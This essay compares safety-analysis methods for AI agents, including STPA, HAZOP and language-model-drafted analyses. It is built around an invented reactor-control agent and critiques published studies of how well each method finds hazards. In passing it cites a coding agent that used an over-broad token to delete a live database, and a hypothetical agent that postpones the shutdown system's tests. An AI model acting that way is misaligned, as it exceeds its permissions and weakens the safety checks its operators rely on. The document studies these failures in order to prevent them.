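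Most of those checks are unnecessary, however. Whether an intruder can reach the shutdown's controller doesn't depend on which command the agent gave, so the team needs to check that only once. The established methods also save work. The security review reuses an analysis that the plant already has, and it drops a scenario once the team finds a safeguard that can't be hacked. Consequence-driven engineering is limited to the worst events, so smaller losses get less attention, which seems acceptable if ordinary security practices cover them.

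Frequent changes to a system are harder to deal with than its size. Marszal and McGlone note that US rules require hazardous plants to revalidate their hazard analyses every five years. If the developer updates the reactor's model every two months, the plant will go through 30 versions in that time. Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to models, tools and code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after a team finishes it.

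The owners can limit the rework by recording what each answer depends on. A new model requires them to retest the software safeguards, but it doesn't affect the relay or the size of the feed vessel. A new login for a contractor affects only the hostile column. If nearly every answer in the table depends on the model, the owners will have to repeat most of the analysis six times a year, so buying another relay may be cheaper.

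## How reliably the methods find hazards

Repeating an analysis several times a year makes sense only if the analysis finds the hazards that matter. People who ask whether a method "works" could mean any of four things:

- Are the hazards on the list real?
- Does the list leave out important ones?
- Would another analyst produce a similar list?
- Is the list worth the time it takes?

A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose there are 40 realistic ways for the invented reactor to explode, and an analyst writes down 50 scenarios, 30 of which are among the 40. The analyst's precision is 60%, because 30 of the 50 scenarios are real, and the recall is 75%, because the analyst found 30 of the 40 real ones. Writing down every scenario that comes to mind would raise the recall but lower the precision by adding false alarms. A second analyst could also find 30 of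 the 40 and share only 20 of them with the first. The two would have the same recall, but each would have missed a third of the real scenarios the other found.

### Why no analysis can prove that it is complete

A reviewer can check precision by asking whether each scenario on the list could really happen. Checking recall would require knowing how many possible scenarios there are in total, which nobody knows, and a complete list of them would make the analysis unnecessary.

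STPA's four types of unsafe command and the Alloy check of the calendar agent are complete only relative to the analyst's model. If the diagram leaves out the pump contractor's own agent, the analysis won't cover that agent, however careful the rest of the work is. Google engineers therefore overstated STPA's coverage in slides for a 2025 USENIX conference, which called its output a "comprehensive list" of the ways a system can have a loss.

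In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) points out that some failures are discovered only through incidents, often years after the design is final. Companies also tend to keep incident records private because of legal liability, so analysts can't easily learn what others missed.

Two analysts who work separately can at least estimate what they have both missed, with the arithmetic that biologists use to count fish in a lake. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ real scenarios, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

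$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If one list has 30 scenarios, another has 24, and 18 appear on both, the estimated total is 40. The two lists together contain 36 different scenarios, so about four are still missing.

The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Suppose both analysts took the same course and ignore contractors' messages. They might have 23 scenarios in common, which gives an estimate of 31, the number they have found between them. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is missing, though a small one is a good reason to keep looking.

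### Fault trees, FMEA and STPA compared

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*. They divided 21 students into three teams of seven. Each team used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. For each task, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

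| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures but took the longest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it less efficient for that reason, which seems unfair because it produced the largest share of requirements per hour.

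The first column, which the researchers call "recall", shows how much each team wrote, not how many of the real hazards the students found. Nobody compared the requirements with a list of known hazards. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately.

The second column is harder to inflate by writing more. However, part of the list of types came from a book by Leveson, who invented STPA, so the list may favour her method. The sample is also only nine reports, from three teams doing three tasks.

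Other comparisons don't settle the question. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a 2014 case study of an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which Leveson and colleagues found that STPA identified hazards the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. This result is plausible, but Leveson and colleagues were testing their own method. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia did not produce significantly more correct solutions to avionics tasks with a newer kind of fault tree than with the ordinary kind.

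Some of these findings probably apply to agents. All three of the students' systems had a controller that acts on sensor readings, as the reactor's agent does, so asking about late commands and missing feedback should help. But the percentages don't apply, because the students had documents describing what each system does, and nobody can write such a document for an agent that can run any command. The experiment also didn't include HAZOP, threat modelling or any attacker.

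### Google's experience with STPA

Google's engineers first used STPA in 2020, on software. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that analysing some of the company's most complex systems took "engineer-weeks" per analysis and found hundreds of scenarios. Because no outage had happened yet, the engineers could apply quick fixes first and plan the larger repairs.

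The main example is an automatic program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service uses less than its share. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far below the real one, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could object, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut caused a major outage.

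An STPA team would reach this scenario in a few steps. "The program cuts the quota below what the service needs" is an unsafe control action, and wrong feedback is one possible cause. Google's engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas but had paid much less attention to the source of the usage figures.

It isn't clear that STPA would have prevented the outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the scenario "quickly jumped out" at the analysts, but they don't say whether the analysts already knew about the outage, which would have made the scenario much easier to pick out. They also say that Google has since anticipated similar problems in many systems, but they don't count the outages avoided or say how many of the hundreds of scenarios were serious. Their account is good evidence that STPA finds real design flaws and that Google considers it worth the effort, but it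 doesn't show what STPA misses or what the same engineers would have found in the same weeks with a HAZOP.

The engineer-weeks also leave out the time spent learning the method. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company has trained staff in STPA since 2021. In one early workshop, seven people brought seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems.

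The work also grows with the number of commands. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The growth in their example is proportional, with up to 16 scenarios per command, though they describe it as potentially exponential. The reactor's agent has three commands, so its analysts would have up to 48 scenarios to write, perhaps a few days' work. An agent with 200 tools could have 3,200, which is another reason to give an agent few tools.

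### How much depends on the analyst

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into PHASE, a set of guidelines for AI systems. They developed it on three cases: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to dose insulin, and image generators that film-makers use for storyboards. None of these is an agent that plans and uses tools.

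The sepsis case shows how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. The model only gives doctors information if they are free to ignore its warnings, but if the hospital requires them to act on every warning, the model in effect controls them, and the diagram has to show that. An analyst who examines only the model might find it accurate enough and miss a hazard that including the doctor can reveal, such as the doctor trusting a wrong warning.

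Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result. They suggest that several analysts, perhaps chosen for their different backgrounds, analyze the same system and compare their lists, but they didn't test this. One author carried out all three analyses and the others reviewed them, so the study can't show how much independent analysts would agree.

Siddique claims that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system, and regards such disagreement as legitimate. That is reasonable when the trees differ only in how they are organized, such as whether a worn pump appears under "cooling" or "maintenance". But if only one of the five engineers notices that the agent can postpone the shutdown system's tests, the other four have missed a serious hazard.

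For this reason, the reactor's owners shouldn't merge several lists by majority vote. A scenario that only the night-shift operator thought of may be the most valuable, and the others can check whether it is possible. They also need to compare the lists by meaning. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, researchers applied STPA to their own AI analysis tool. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models because it matched items by their labels.

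In the car industry, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SAFARI* that two safety engineers agreed on about 90% of the entries in a large set of hazard analyses. The engineers were reviewing answers that others had already written. Two people writing their own analyses from scratch would probably agree much less.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can draft a hazard analysis in minutes, which would remove much of the cost. Siddique summarises several early tests. In one, 64% of a model's responses contained something useful. In another, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four models wrote for HAZOPs made sense. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT wrote. The tests used older models and mostly measured whether the output was right, not what it left out.

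SAFARI is a much larger test, with 3,000 cases that Wu and colleagues collected from real car projects, all about a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. Under the industry's safety standard, engineers describe what could happen and who is in danger, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily the driver could avoid it. A fixed table turns the three ratings into a risk class. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, did the same for 1,000 of the cases, each with two kinds of prompt.

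The models were poor at choosing the risk class. The best scored 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A short set of fixed rules, with no AI, scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised one model's accuracy from 24% to 53%, the highest in the test. But across all nine models, the share of risky cases wrongly placed in the class needing no special safety measures rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Cases that do belong in that class are common in the dataset, so a model can become more accurate by underrating risk. An owner who chose a prompt by accuracy alone might pick the more dangerous one.

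Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at describing hazards than at rating them. This slightly overstates how well the models describe hazards. They nearly always identified the people in danger, but when another language model scored their account of the chain of causes, the best score was 0.2 out of 1. The scoring may have been too harsh, however. In one published example, the researchers fault the model for omitting details such as the downhill road in the experts' answer, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

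The larger limitation is that every prompt already named the malfunction and the hazard, so SAFARI tests whether a model can describe and rate a hazard that someone else has found. Newer models may well score higher, but a high score wouldn't show that they can find hazards that nobody has named for them.

### When the AI writes the first draft

The obvious way to use an unreliable model is to let it write a draft and have an expert correct it. Siddique argues that this can leave the expert worse off than working alone, for four reasons:

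- The draft suggests which kinds of hazard are relevant, so others are harder to think of.
- Checking the draft takes up time that the expert would have spent looking for what it left out.
- Experts doubt a hazard that they found and the AI didn't.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule.

Siddique puts numbers on this. Suppose an expert working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The first three effects leave the expert with 80%, 30% and 70% of their ability to find what the AI missed, and the shorter schedule leaves 60% of the time. Multiplying these gives

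$$0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.10$$

so the expert finds only about 8.6% of the hazards missing from the draft, and the two together find

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.086 \approx 0.68$$

or 68%, well below the expert's 85% alone. If the expert instead writes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps, the model predicts 90%.

Siddique says that none of these values is a measurement. The paper also miscalculates the minimum share of hazards the AI must find for the draft-first arrangement to do no harm. It gives 74%, but its own formula gives 84%. The comparison with a third arrangement, in which three experts and an AI work separately and then combine their lists, is misleading too. Siddique's formula gives 88% for this group, three percentage points more than for one expert, but it also gives 88% for the three experts without the AI, so almost all of the gain comes from the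 extra people.

The general idea has better support than the numbers. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Until someone runs a similar experiment with safety engineers, it seems wise for the reactor's analysts to write their own list before they see the AI's. This takes little effort and keeps the two lists independent enough to compare.

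### An AI tool that analysed itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* gives 29 principles for its tool, 21 about the analyses the tool writes and 8 about the software around it. The researchers had language models analyse the tool's description with STPA and counted how many of the principles appeared in the results.

Two strong models together produced 18 of the 21 and all 8. A weaker pair produced 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. The researchers take this as evidence that the principles follow from the tool's design and that the model's ability is the limiting factor.

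However, the prompt in these runs contained the principles. The models weren't simply copying them, because with the same prompt they mentioned almost none of the 8 when they analysed a car's emergency brake. But describing the remedy makes a hazard easier to find, so the runs without the principles are better evidence. In those runs, the weaker pair still found between 4 and 5 of the 8 on average. The researchers don't report that test for the stronger pair.

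The count is rough because a program made it by searching the text for keywords. When the researchers lengthened the tool's description from 66 words to 490 without adding any parts, the score rose from 4 of 8 to 8 of 8. They also report that longer lists of principles led to better coverage in an earlier test, but not when they repeated the test under controlled conditions.

The choice of model made a large difference on ordinary systems too. Given the same instructions and the same three machines, one of them an infusion pump, one company's model generated an average of 45 unsafe control actions per machine and another's generated 183. No safety engineer scored either list, so nobody knows whether the longer one contained more real hazards or just more repetition. A plant that relied on one model would also be unable to tell whether its list was incomplete or repetitive.

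### Testing the methods on past incidents

A fairer test would use incidents whose causes are already known. Researchers would describe a system as it was the day before the incident, give the description to analysts who don't know what happened, and count how many find the scenario that occurred.

Researchers could run such a test on the PocketOS deletion. They would give the analysts a description of the coding agent, its tools, the files it could read and the hosting company's rules for deleting data. The researchers would set the scoring rules before the analysts started. An analyst might get full credit for "the agent finds a token with too much authority and deletes the live database", half for "the agent deletes live data", and none for "the agent makes a mistake".

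Several things could spoil the result. If the person who writes the description knows the outcome, they may give away the answer by giving the token its own paragraph. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should write the description, or the description should cover every token and file in the same detail. Unpublished incidents are better than famous ones, which analysts may have read about and a language model's training data may include. An analyst who submits 1,000 scenarios will probably include the right one, so all analysts should have the same number of hours and submit the same number of scenarios, say the 20 they consider most important.

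The test would also need many incidents. If analysts using one method find 12 of 20, the method's true success rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Even a large sample would contain only hazards that got past the safeguards of the time, and those hazards are probably harder to find than average.

None of the studies above is such a test. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no known incidents to compare the students' work with, and Google's account doesn't show that its analysts were unaware of the outage. The tests of language models compared the models' output with experts' answers or with the developers' own principles.

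A company can collect similar evidence without hiring anyone if it dates its hazard analyses and keeps the old versions. Whenever an agent causes an incident or a near miss, someone checks whether the latest analysis written beforehand included that scenario. The analysts can't have known the outcome when they wrote it. If the reactor's agent has ten near misses in a year and only four were in the analysis, the owners learn how many the analysis missed, which no reviewer could have told them.
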